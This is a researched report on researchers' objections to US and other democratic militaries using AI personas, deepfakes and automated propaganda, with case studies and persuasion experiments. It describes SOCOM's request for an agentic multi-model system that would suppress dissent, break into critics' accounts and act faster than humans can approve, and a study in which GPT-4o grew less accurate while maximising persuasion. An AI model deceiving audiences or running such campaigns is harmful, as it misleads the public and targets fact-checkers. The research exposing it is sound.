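# Why disinformation researchers oppose democracies using AI personas and deepfakes

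## What the military asked for and why researchers objected

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does. Governments run both overt operations, which disclose their sponsor somewhere, if only on an "About" page, and covert ones, which hide or falsify it. In the late 2010s, a small field of researchers formed in universities, think tanks and specialist companies to expose covert operations on social media. For the first few years, they wrote mostly about Russia, Iran and China. Since 2020, some have also criticised democracies, especially the United States, for running fake accounts with AI-generated faces and for seeking deepfakes and automated propaganda systems.

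Critics raise four main objections. Fakes erode trust in all information, even true information. Material aimed at foreigners can reach the sponsor's own public (spillover). A government that uses fakes is in a weak position to condemn anyone else's, and its example gives other states an excuse to do the same. Many critics also think the tools do not work.

An AI persona is an invented person online whose face, voice or writing is generated by AI. Early personas needed only a profile picture, which operators usually made with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of programs trained against each other. One program generates faces and the other tries to tell them from photographs, until the second mostly fails. A reverse image search can expose a stolen profile picture, but a generated face has no original to find. A deepfake is an AI-made image, audio clip or video meant to pass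 as a genuine recording, typically of a real person saying something they never said. The two overlap when an invented person appears on video.

The American requests come from US Special Operations Command (SOCOM), which oversees the elite units of the armed services and buys equipment for them. The requests fall under Military Information Support Operations (MISO), the Pentagon's term for psychological operations. In a 2022 SOCOM briefing, *Military Information Support Operations (MISO)*, Richards described these as planned operations that convey selected information to foreign audiences "to influence their emotions, motives, objective reasoning" and ultimately their behaviour. The aims include deceiving and demoralising enemy fighters. The equipment in the briefing was mostly loudspeakers, printing presses and portable radio and television transmitters, with a budget of about $8.5 million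 for 2023. The briefing also listed artificial intelligence as an area of interest.

### Three requests

In March 2023, Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* that SOCOM had added a section in October 2022 to a wish list first published in 2020. SOCOM was seeking better means of "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns". American officials normally use the last term for other countries' conduct. SOCOM wanted a "next generation" of deepfake technology for use "via non-traditional channels in relevant peer/near peer environments", as quoted in Conservative Daily News (2023). "Peer" here means states of comparable military strength, presumably China and Russia. SOCOM also wanted to take over internet-connected household devices and use them to learn which messages a local population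 would accept.

The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023) reproduces the announcement, in which SOCOM invites companies, universities and individuals to submit proposals until the end of 2025 for technology that troops could have within five to seven years. This wish list shows little more than intent, and Biddle's stories report no contract for any of the three capabilities and no operation that used one.

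In October 2024, Biddle reported a request for fake internet users. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* attributes this next request to Joint Special Operations Command, a part of SOCOM. Each invented user was to be "recognizable as human" and to come with several facial expressions, photographs good enough for a government identity document, and sound. The command also hoped for "selfie video" with a matching false background that social media algorithms could not detect. Its stated purpose was to "gather information from public online forums", which is undercover collection rather than propaganda, though the same personas could also send messages. The specification seems to exceed that purpose, since reading a public forum does not require an identity photograph. Biddle guessed that SOCOM might want to defeat "liveness" checks, in which a service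 asks an applicant for a selfie video as proof of being real.

By August 2025 the interest had moved from generating fake faces to automating the work of running a campaign. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* reported that SOCOM wanted "agentic" systems made of several large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. An agentic system pursues a goal with little human instruction, and a multi-agent one divides the work, so that one model might read incoming posts while another drafts replies. SOCOM's system was to scrape online discussion, answer posts, "suppress dissenting arguments" and write source material that friendly accounts could then cite. It was also to gain access to the profiles, networks and systems of people trying to discredit its messages, and use what it found to aim more persuasive messages at them. Those people could include local fact-checkers and researchers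 who expose influence operations. Planners would rehearse campaigns on simulated individuals and societies.

SOCOM's reason for wanting these tools was that the online environment moves too fast for military staff to keep up. Its spokesperson, Dan Lessard, told The Intercept that all its AI tools operate under human oversight and decision-making, and that its internet operations follow US law and do not target Americans. But if staff are too slow to answer posts themselves, they can hardly approve each reply from a system that answers in real time. Human oversight might instead mean that a person sets the goals and limits and checks samples afterwards, which is a much weaker safeguard.

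### The case against "good fakes"

The researchers' fullest early statement of their position came before all three requests and concerns a French operation. On 15 December 2020, Gleicher and Agranovich (2020) announced in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from France and Russia* that Facebook had taken down one network from France and two from Russia. Facebook removed them for coordinated inauthentic behavior, its term for groups of accounts that work together while hiding who runs them. The French network had 84 Facebook accounts, 6 pages, 9 groups and 14 Instagram accounts. According to the Associated Press' *Facebook removes French, Russian accounts active in Africa*, Facebook told the press that it had never before acted against a network tied to individuals associated with a Western government.

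Facebook gave the material in advance to Graphika, a company that analyses social media, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. The two published a joint report, *More-Troll Kombat* (2020), on the day of Facebook's announcement. The investigation had found links to "individuals associated with French military", but neither Facebook nor the researchers offered evidence that the French state or army was involved as an institution.

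The operation began in Mali in 2018, where fake accounts posing as locals praised French and Malian troops and mocked jihadists. The French operators of a second branch, in the Central African Republic, began to focus on denouncing "Russian trolls" in November 2019, just after Facebook removed accounts tied to Yevgeny Prigozhin, the Russian financier behind the Wagner mercenary group. They used a fake account with the boxer Muhammad Ali as its profile picture to set up a group called "Anti fake news Centrafrique". In October 2020, they posted a photograph in the group that they said showed 1,000 Russian mercenaries arriving secretly in Africa. Graphika traced it to a picture of Russian military medics landing in Kyrgyzstan to help with Covid-19, which the operators had apparently mirrored and recoloured to make the forgery harder to spot.

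The operation reached almost nobody. The anti-fake-news group had 34 followers, and the most popular video on the operation's anti-Russian YouTube channel had 151 views, while the largest Russian page about the country had 50,000 followers. Ben Nimmo, then at Graphika, told Reuters that the rivals were like "two troll teams arm wrestling, with nobody else really paying attention" (quoted in Meduza, 2020).

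Graphika and Stanford gave several reasons why "good fakes" are a bad answer to "bad fakes". Covert operations carry a high risk because they discredit their own side if detected. On this point the researchers could quote a 2018 report by policy staff of the French foreign and armed forces ministries, which had warned that clandestine operations, if exposed, "can jeopardize the very credibility of the source". The researchers put more weight on damage to public discussion. Fake accounts and doctored evidence make people suspicious of everyone online, which increases polarisation and leaves less room for agreement based on evidence. While targeting each other, both sides accused apparently genuine users of being trolls, and a false fact-checking group casts doubt on real ones. Finally, by copying the trolls' methods, the French operators helped to keep those methods going and were "implicitly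 justifying" them.

The operation best supports the point about backfire. In May 2020 a Russian persona publicly accused three accounts of being French agents, and Graphika found that two of them did belong to the French network, so the French operators had given their opponents something true to expose. The claim about public suspicion is an inference. The report documents the false accusations but does not show any change in what Central Africans believed, and with audiences this small there was probably little change to measure. The researchers also found that the French operators stayed out of electoral politics, which counts in their favour, while the Russian network openly backed the president's re-election.

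Little of this involved AI. Two accounts appear to have used GAN-generated faces, while others used stolen or stock photographs. The researchers condemned fake accounts and forged evidence, however they were made. Better tools would make both cheaper to produce and harder to detect, and their objection would then apply to more of them.

### Objections to the American requests

Graphika and Stanford were writing about networks that a platform had already removed. Their 2022 report "Unheard Voice" also covered removed networks, in that case covert pro-American accounts. The best-known criticism of SOCOM's requests comes from other people, whom Biddle asked for comment.

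In March 2023 Chris Meserole, who then headed the AI and emerging technology programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told The Intercept that the Pentagon "should not be fighting fire with fire". He argued that deepfakes erode the foundation of democracy by casting doubt on all content, "whether real or synthetic". The argument rests on the liar's dividend, researchers' term for a liar's ability to dismiss a true recording as fake when people know that convincing fakes exist. It depends on people discovering, or at least suspecting, that deepfakes are being used. A deepfake that nobody ever detects instead does harm by making people believe something false. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner had made a similar argument four years earlier, when they wrote to internet companies that a public unable to trust recorded events would have "a corrosive impact on our democracy".

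Meserole also said that if the military is going to use deepfakes in targeted operations, their use must be subject to review and oversight. The objection is conditional, and the line about fire alone makes Meserole sound more opposed to any use than the full statement supports.

Max Rizzuto, a deepfakes researcher at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), another Washington group that investigates online manipulation, had more practical worries. Where people get their news outside traditional media, a manipulation could get "pretty far" before any local authority stopped or rebutted it. Rizzuto also thought platforms can't moderate deepfakes as they moderate other content, because the technology has "more in common with conversations around nuclear nonproliferation". The comparison suggests that restraint has to come from the states that could build deepfakes, because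 nobody can police the technology well after it spreads. In the same article, the reporter separately warns that Pentagon deepfakes could flow back to the United States, but Rizzuto was talking about harm in the place where the fake is released.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, came closest to a flat refusal when responding in 2024 to the request for invented internet users. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the technology has "no legitimate use cases besides deception" and that American interest in it "will only embolden other militaries or adversaries to do the same". Investigators had already caught Russia and China using deepfaked video and avatars, as the article reports, so American adoption could encourage the practice and make it look normal but could not start it. Khlaaf is right about deception, since a false identity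 deceives whatever its purpose. But spies and police have long worked under cover, and a persona that only reads a forum does less to corrupt the discussion than one that joins in and argues, a distinction Khlaaf does not make in the quoted remarks.

Daniel Byman, a professor of security studies at Georgetown University who also sat on a State Department advisory board, said the same request reflected a conflict inside the government. Much of the government wants the public to believe what it says, while other parts have the job of deceiving people. Byman therefore thought it reasonable to worry that the United States would look hypocritical. In September 2023 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly warned about deepfakes, and in January 2024 the State Department announced a framework against foreign information manipulation, which it called a tool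 of authoritarian governments. A state accused of such manipulation can now respond by pointing to SOCOM's wish list, a tactic known as whataboutism. Byman also asked whether some Americans would grow more suspicious of information from their own government. Unlike spillover, this could happen without any American seeing a fake, because reading about the programme would be enough.

Byman was describing drawbacks that a government might still decide to accept, and he and Meserole have both helped propose a process for making that decision. A similar worry reached the Pentagon, which reviewed its clandestine online work after "Unheard Voice". DiResta (2026) wrote in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* that the concern covered the methods as well as false claims, because fake personas could damage American credibility even when the information was true. Emerson Brooking, a colleague of Rizzuto's at DFRLab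 and a former Pentagon adviser, is the most persistent advocate of a separate objection, that such campaigns mostly fail.

### Who the critics are

The quotations from Meserole, Rizzuto, Khlaaf and Byman all come from two stories by Biddle, a reporter at an outlet openly hostile to Pentagon propaganda. Biddle chose whom to call and what to quote. Nobody has polled the field, and four quotations cannot show how many researchers disagree with them or are undecided.

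Some of the critics have close ties to government. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) calls Graphika a "Pentagon information warfare contractor", and Graphika advertises that it has briefed more than 60 government agencies and that NATO uses its work. A company with such clients has little commercial reason to embarrass Western militaries, which lends some weight to its criticism of the French operation. Because it works for governments, Graphika is also not neutral about what they should buy instead.

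The Stanford Internet Observatory no longer exists in the form that produced these reports. In June 2024 Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that its founding director, Alex Stamos, had left the previous November, that the university had not renewed the contract of its research director, Renée DiResta, and that other staff had been told to look for jobs. Conservative groups had sued the observatory and its researchers three times, and House Republicans had subpoenaed its documents. They accused it of helping the government censor Americans' speech; their complaint did not concern its work on Pentagon accounts. Stanford disputed the word "dismantled" and said the work, including that on child safety, was continuing under new leadership. Jeff Hancock, a communication professor, took over what remained. DiResta moved to Georgetown, where she still investigates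 news sites linked to the Pentagon.

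## What exposed operations show about reach, detection and spillover

The French operators of 2020 reached almost nobody, but one small network is weak evidence. A larger sample became available after Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of pro-Western accounts in July and August 2022 and gave researchers part of the data. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, covers 299,566 tweets from 146 Twitter accounts, along with 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Neither company shared the technical evidence behind its removals, so the researchers relied on the posts, the profiles and other public information.

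### Fake faces and sham newspapers

The researchers began by separating overt accounts from covert ones, using samples of posts, account metadata and profile descriptions. They set aside the Twitter accounts linked to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a SOCOM programme from about 2008 that ran foreign-language news sites and acknowledged its military sponsorship. They sorted the covert accounts into four campaigns, aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East.

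The two sets were not entirely separate. Until May 2021, the profile of a Twitter account named "Discoverer" in Arabic listed its location as Florida and its affiliation as CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East and Central Asia. The account later dropped the affiliation and began using a GAN-generated face. A Facebook page with the same name and face posed as an Iraqi man.

Graphika and Stanford described the campaigns as "of unclear origin" and did not attribute the covert accounts to the US military. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", and Meta named the United States, but neither company named an organisation.

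The generated faces were easy to spot. GAN programs of that period put the eyes in the same place in every portrait, so the researchers could lay a suspect picture over known GAN images and see the eyes line up. Ears and teeth also often came out wrong. Some operators made collages instead, such as one of a man with a torso from a 2012 fashion blog and a head from somewhere else.

The campaigns also made mistakes that better portraits would not have fixed. Accounts in three of the four campaigns posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. Ten sham news outlets targeted Central Asia, including one that promised "absolute facts" and published a word-for-word Russian translation of a US embassy bulletin. Another ran articles translated literally from English into stilted Russian. An Iranian outlet that claimed no affiliation with any organisation mentioned CENTCOM in at least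 50 articles.

The average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and the two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data were overt ones that declared their connection to the US military. Two videos from the Central Asian outlets were exceptions, drawing hundreds of thousands of views on Facebook. One dealt with Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, but the other, which did little to advance American foreign policy, showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

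These numbers are strong evidence that the accounts failed to get other people to spread their message. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, since people can believe a post without liking it, and vice versa. The study also did not compare personas with GAN faces against personas with stolen photographs, so it cannot show whether AI helped or hurt. The comparison with the overt accounts was not controlled either, because those accounts may have differed in age, subject and budget.

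### The Pentagon's review and the anti-vaccine campaign

The Pentagon responded within weeks by opening a review. In September 2022, Nakashima reported in *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* (The Washington Post) that Colin Kahl, the under secretary of defense for policy, had told the commands that run psychological operations online to give a full account of their activities by the following month. Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed the review but would not say whether the military had run the accounts. He left open the possibility that another part of the government was responsible, according to an agency report in Malay Mail (2022).

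A Reuters investigation in June 2024, republished by TimesLIVE as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), revealed much of what had happened. In the spring of 2020, Chinese officials were suggesting that an American soldier had brought Covid-19 to Wuhan, and China was offering masks and vaccines to poorer countries. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations in the Pacific, pressed for a response. Military staff and contractors in Tampa, Florida, then posed as Filipinos online and attacked the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which would be the first available in the Philippines. Reuters identified at least 300 of these accounts on X. Most were created in the summer of 2020 and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus".

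CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, which played on fears that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and were therefore forbidden. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork material, and many Islamic authorities would have allowed it during a pandemic even if it had. X used IP addresses and browser data to trace more than 150 fake accounts to CENTCOM and its contractors in Tampa. A senior defence official told Reuters that the Stanford researchers had flagged some of the same accounts in 2022. Later reporting therefore identified who ran at least part of the network, which "Unheard Voice" had not done.

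One officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective". At least six senior State Department officials had objected at the time, and one recalled arguing that "we're stooping lower than the Chinese". Daniel Lucey, an infectious disease specialist at Dartmouth and a former military physician, called the campaign indefensible and feared it could undermine trust in all vaccines, including American ones. Greg Treverton, a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, said it "crosses a line". Within two weeks, the Philippine Senate's foreign relations committee put the allegations on the agenda of a public hearing (*Public Hearing of the Committee on Foreign Relations*, 2024).

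Nobody has measured the campaign's effect. The accounts together had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. By June 2021 the Philippines had fully vaccinated only 2.1 million of its 114 million people, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a troubled dengue programme in 2016, and distrusted China over the South China Sea. Esperanza Cabral, a former health secretary, was sure that many people had died of Covid-19 unnecessarily. That may well be true even if the campaign did not cause those deaths. The ethical objection holds even if few people listened, because the officers could not have known that beforehand. From Reuters' description, the campaign appears to have relied on impersonation and crude memes, not AI.

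Facebook's staff had easily identified the military's accounts by the summer of 2020 and warned the Pentagon, which promised to stop its Covid-19 propaganda but continued it. The company's complaints reached the new Biden administration, which ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in the spring of 2021. According to the defence official, an internal review began late that year and intensified after "Unheard Voice", so the public report accelerated a process the platforms had started.

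The review led to rules that require commanders to work closely with American diplomats in the target country and limit messages aimed at whole populations. A person with direct knowledge of the review told Reuters that it also found that the main contractor, General Dynamics Information Technology, had done too little to hide where the accounts came from, and that military leaders had failed to control their contractors. The finding about concealment can be read as a case for better fakes, such as the personas with matching selfie videos that special operations buyers requested in 2024, although nothing on the public record ties that request to the review. In February 2024 the same contractor won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

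### A fake video during a real air strike

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, documented the clearest case of AI-made video in a covert operation probably run by a democracy. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The operators created nearly all the accounts in 2023 but did almost all their posting after January 2025.

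On 23 June 2025, Israeli aircraft struck Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from about 11:17 a.m. to 12:18 p.m. At 12:05, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show a bomb hitting the prison entrance. Several international news outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36, the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go to the prison and free the inmates. Most of these posts drew almost no response, but one got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. No crowd came, but the posts were physically dangerous because they invited civilians to a site that aircraft had just bombed.

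Fittarelli and colleagues have high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated, but they "cannot conclusively attribute" them. They think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the operation, mainly because it would have been hard to prepare the video so quickly without advance knowledge of the strike. They give American involvement a "medium-high" likelihood and any other government a low one. A democracy is behind the network under both leading hypotheses, but American involvement is too likely for Israel's role to be treated as settled.

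This case complicates the claim that such operations reach nobody. The personas were unremarkable. Of the 53, 30 hid their faces and others used stock photographs or pictures that also appear on Pinterest. The fake video spread because journalists wanted footage of a real event and none existed yet. The first genuine video of the aftermath that the researchers could find on X appeared a minute after the fake. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, also reposted the fake, knowingly or not. If Israel did run the operation, his repost exposed its own public to the fake.

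### News sites that admit their sponsor in small print

The American operations exposed in 2026, Al-Fassel in Arabic and Pishtaz News in Farsi, began publishing in 2023 as apparently ordinary news outlets. Their "About" pages disclose that the US government funds them, but their Instagram accounts do not. Two specialists in synthetic media told The Intercept that a newsreader in one Al-Fassel video was probably AI-generated. One cited how rarely he blinked, and the other cited oddities in his skin, hands and teeth. Neither outlet has many followers. When The Intercept checked, Al-Fassel had about 2,400 on X and Pishtaz had 132.

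DiResta used the code behind the two sites to find five more, which publish in languages including Russian, Spanish, Ukrainian and Korean. Posts from the main X accounts of all seven drew more than 67 million views. One outlet, Entorno Diario, accounted for over 56 million of those with 227 Spanish-language posts, an average of about 247,000 views each. Its English account carried similar material but averaged 18 views per post. Views would also jump into the hundreds of thousands or millions and then drop back to almost nothing. DiResta concluded that somebody had bought the views as advertising. This is an inference, because X has no full public archive of advertisements, but Google's archive shows General Dynamics Information Technology running advertisements for all seven sites. That links the contractor to the sites' promotion but doesn't prove who commissions or approves the articles.

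Much of the content was true. DiResta checked 42 Entorno Diario articles that the outlet had promoted on X and found one major factual error, which confused two criminal groups, the Gulf Clan and the Gulf Cartel. The slant came from what the outlet chose to report. About 70% of the recovered articles mentioned China, apparently never favourably. One article linked a woman's murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's delays in building a nearby hospital.

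Some readers were suspicious. In 31 replies, people asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to check Entorno Diario's claims, and one user asked who was paying for the advertisement. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one person who correctly identified the US government as the funder. In the replies she reviewed, Grok assessed individual claims but never mentioned who funded the sites. Small-print disclosure evidently reaches few of the people who see the posts.

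The newest site, La Tilde, targets Latin America and mixes personal finance advice with praise for American military operations. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* cites a defence official who said that SOCOM's branch for the region operates the site. Detection software flagged several articles as partly or wholly machine-written. Such software makes mistakes, but the illustrations are more clearly AI-generated, since their file names contain fragments of the prompts that produced them.

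These sites are semi-overt. They disclose their funding, but where few people look, and DiResta found no sign that they rely on fake supporters to spread their articles. At least part of the American effort seems to have moved from invented people to paid advertising, which is roughly what critics of fake accounts would have wanted, apart from the poor labelling. The sites hardly use AI personas, so they offer little evidence of whether such personas work. Covert work may also be continuing, since a successful covert campaign would stay hidden.

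### Where the material ended up

American law bars the military from aiming propaganda at Americans, and Reuters found no evidence that the anti-vaccine campaign did so. But such material can reach Americans without being aimed at them. On 27 March 2026, the day Al-Fassel published a story about the collapse of Iran's alliances, a user posted it on FreeRepublic, a conservative American message board. The Intercept also found Al-Fassel cited in a 2024 article in the academic journal Survival, an annual report by Sweden's state defence research agency, a submission to a UN committee, and several entries in Grokipedia, X's Wikipedia-style encyclopedia.

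Only the message board is a clear case of spillover to Americans. The Survival article's author works in Canada, and the Swedish report was written in Europe. Americans can read Grokipedia, but nobody has measured who read the entries. These few cases all involve text from semi-overt sites rather than personas or deepfakes.

These citations matter more than their number suggests. Social media posts fade within days, but a citation gives the claim some of the standing of the journal or agency that cites it, and later readers see the citation without the source's "About" page. Covert material can also be cited. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory found that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had embedded an Instagram post from one of the sham Iranian news sites.

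### Does AI make campaigns "stupider"?

When SOCOM's request for automated propaganda became public in 2025, Emerson Brooking told The Intercept that "AI tends to make these campaigns stupider, not more effective". He cited Russia's AI programs, which he considered poor, and the American record of failure and embarrassment. He also worried that officers who know little about a country might ask a language model what its people think and get answers that tend to match what the officers already want to hear. He was equally scathing about the quality of La Tilde, but conceded that a military that can produce news outlets "at the flip of a switch" can change targets quickly.

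The best support for Brooking comes from Graphika, a company that tracks these campaigns. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) reviewed nine operations for the company, mostly linked to Russia or China, and found that AI had helped operators produce more content faster, but that quality stayed low and genuine engagement limited. Operators of the Russian network CopyCop, which set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left their AI prompts in the published articles. A Chinese network that rewrote state television reports to disguise their origin left the broadcaster's logo on some pictures.

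What counts as "limited" depends on the measure. The channels of Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers but few convincing comments. France's agency against foreign digital interference judged that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility, even though its posts drew little engagement. Showing that AI made influence operations "stupider" would require comparing the same operators before and after they adopted it, which the review does not do. The sham outlets described in "Unheard Voice" were clumsy without language models, and a current model would have given them fluent Russian.

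Researchers can study only operations that somebody has caught, and careless ones are easier to catch. A persona good enough to escape notice appears in neither *Cheap Tricks* nor "Unheard Voice", so both will make the average operation look worse than it is, by an unknown amount.

OpenAI can see what operators type into ChatGPT as well as what they publish. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign whose accounts the company had banned. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the findings for The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write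 scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials, which are better evidence of reach than the number of likes.

The Russians' success did not come mainly from AI. The local employees seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

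The Iranian campaign allows a rough comparison between two uses of AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these pieces between July 2025 and October 2026. The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which hardly anyone liked or answered. Brooking's description fits the comments but not the seven journalists, who are AI personas at least in their writing and who fooled professional editors for more than a year. Unlike the comment accounts, the journalists offered long articles that editors wanted to print.

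## What experiments show about trust, persuasion and charges of hypocrisy

Records of exposed operations show posts and views, but seldom what anyone came to believe. Experiments can measure belief, because researchers randomly choose who sees a message and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. Experiments have at least partly tested three of the critics' claims: that fakes make people doubt true information, that AI propaganda does not persuade, and that a country's own misconduct weakens its condemnation of others.

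### Doubt about true information

In an early experiment from 2020, reported in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick showed deepfakes to a large representative sample of the British population. The videos more often left viewers uncertain than fooled them, and this uncertainty lowered trust in news on social media. The evidence for this last effect is weaker, because researchers can randomise who sees a deepfake but not who feels uncertain afterwards.

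*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments that directly tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real reports fake. The experiments included 15,287 American adults and ran between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a real report of a politician saying something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some were then told that the politician had not responded, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the report fake. One version of the statement played on how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

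The politician's false statements worked against written reports. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw either false statement. Even supporters of the opposing party softened a little. Three of the four tests against video found no benefit. In the fourth, held in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents helped somewhat. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021, but Schiff and colleagues could not tell whether this, the election or a difference between the samples explained the change. All five experiments took place before convincing AI video became cheap, so politicians may now find it easier to discredit real footage.

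Two of the findings are awkward for the critics. Trust in the media was no lower after a false claim that a report was fake than after silence. Claiming that a report was fake also did not work significantly better than simply denying it, so much of the dividend may be the long-standing benefit of denial. The experiments did not vary how many fakes were in circulation, so they cannot show that a government makes lying more effective by adding to them, which Meserole's argument requires.

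In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed 2,085 people invented scandals about an innocent politician, involving sex, corruption or prejudice. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation and made participants less likely to say they would vote for the politician, while text-only fakes did neither. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing, which fits Graphika and Stanford's view that the forgery matters more than the method. Fact-checks by journalists could reduce the harm.

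In another experiment, deepfakes of a public bridge collapsing increased distrust of government among Americans but not among Singaporeans. The Americans may have become more distrustful because the deepfakes deceived them into believing that the bridge fell, rather than because they caused general doubt. Effects on trust evidently vary by country, so a British or American result may not hold where the Pentagon's messages appear.

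### Why critics fear suspicion more than any single fake

An example with assumed numbers helps explain the critics' priorities. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clips are fake, and that viewers flag 70% of the fakes but also wrongly doubt 20% of the 980 real clips. They would catch 14 fakes and doubt 196 real clips, or 14 real clips for every fake caught.

If news of government deepfakes makes viewers warier and wrongful doubt rises to 30%, they will doubt 294 real clips, 98 more than before. Their wariness should also help them spot fakes, but there are only six uncaught fakes left to spot. A general rise in suspicion affects every real clip they see, while one extra fake can mislead them about one event.

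The result depends on fakes being rare. If 500 of 1,000 clips were fake and suspicion of both real and fake clips rose by ten percentage points, viewers would catch 50 more fakes but also doubt 50 more real clips. The calculation also gives every clip equal weight, although a fake video of an air strike can do more harm than doubt about 98 trivial videos.

Wariness doesn't have to be indiscriminate. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five short kinds of training on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, a game and practice with feedback. The training improved people's ability to tell deepfake images from real ones by up to 13 percentage points without lowering their trust in the real ones. The experiment covered only still images, and tips about telltale flaws will become less useful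 as image generators improve. Even so, teaching people to recognise fakes may have a very different effect from merely telling them that fakes are everywhere.

### Whether AI propaganda persuades

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues surveyed 8,221 American adults in December 2021 for *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns probably aligned with Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, an early large language model, write new articles on the same topics. Each article made a central claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version.

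Agreement reached 52.7%, closing the gap, when a fluent English speaker improved the instructions and the researchers counted only the best of three outputs per topic. That figure overstates what a propagandist could expect, because the researchers used readers' answers to identify the best articles, and a propagandist would have to guess. Three of the researchers on this study, which showed that machine-written propaganda can persuade, worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, the group behind "Unheard Voice".

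GPT-3 is very old by the standards of 2026, and the experiment tested specially made articles rather than a real campaign. *Generative propaganda* (2025) compared one operation before and after it adopted AI, which Graphika's review did not do. It studied DC Weekly, a Russian-backed site, and tested readers' reactions to its articles on the war in Ukraine from both periods. AI greatly increased the site's output without making the articles less credible or persuasive, according to Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. This site, at least, was an exception to Brooking's claim that AI tends to make propaganda "stupider".

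The system that SOCOM requested in 2025 would also reply to people, and conversation persuades better than a fixed text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while a 200-word message moved it by about 7. A follow-up on GPT-4o found that 36–42% of the effect remained after a month.

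The most persuasive tactic was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, or claims that looked like them. When instructed to do this, one version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to persuasion on average. This suggests that SOCOM would gain little from tailoring messages to individual opponents, although the researchers used only attitudes and basic personal details, not the kind of private data SOCOM might obtain.

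In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The AI systems out-persuaded elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. They seem to have done so largely by writing more, averaging 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

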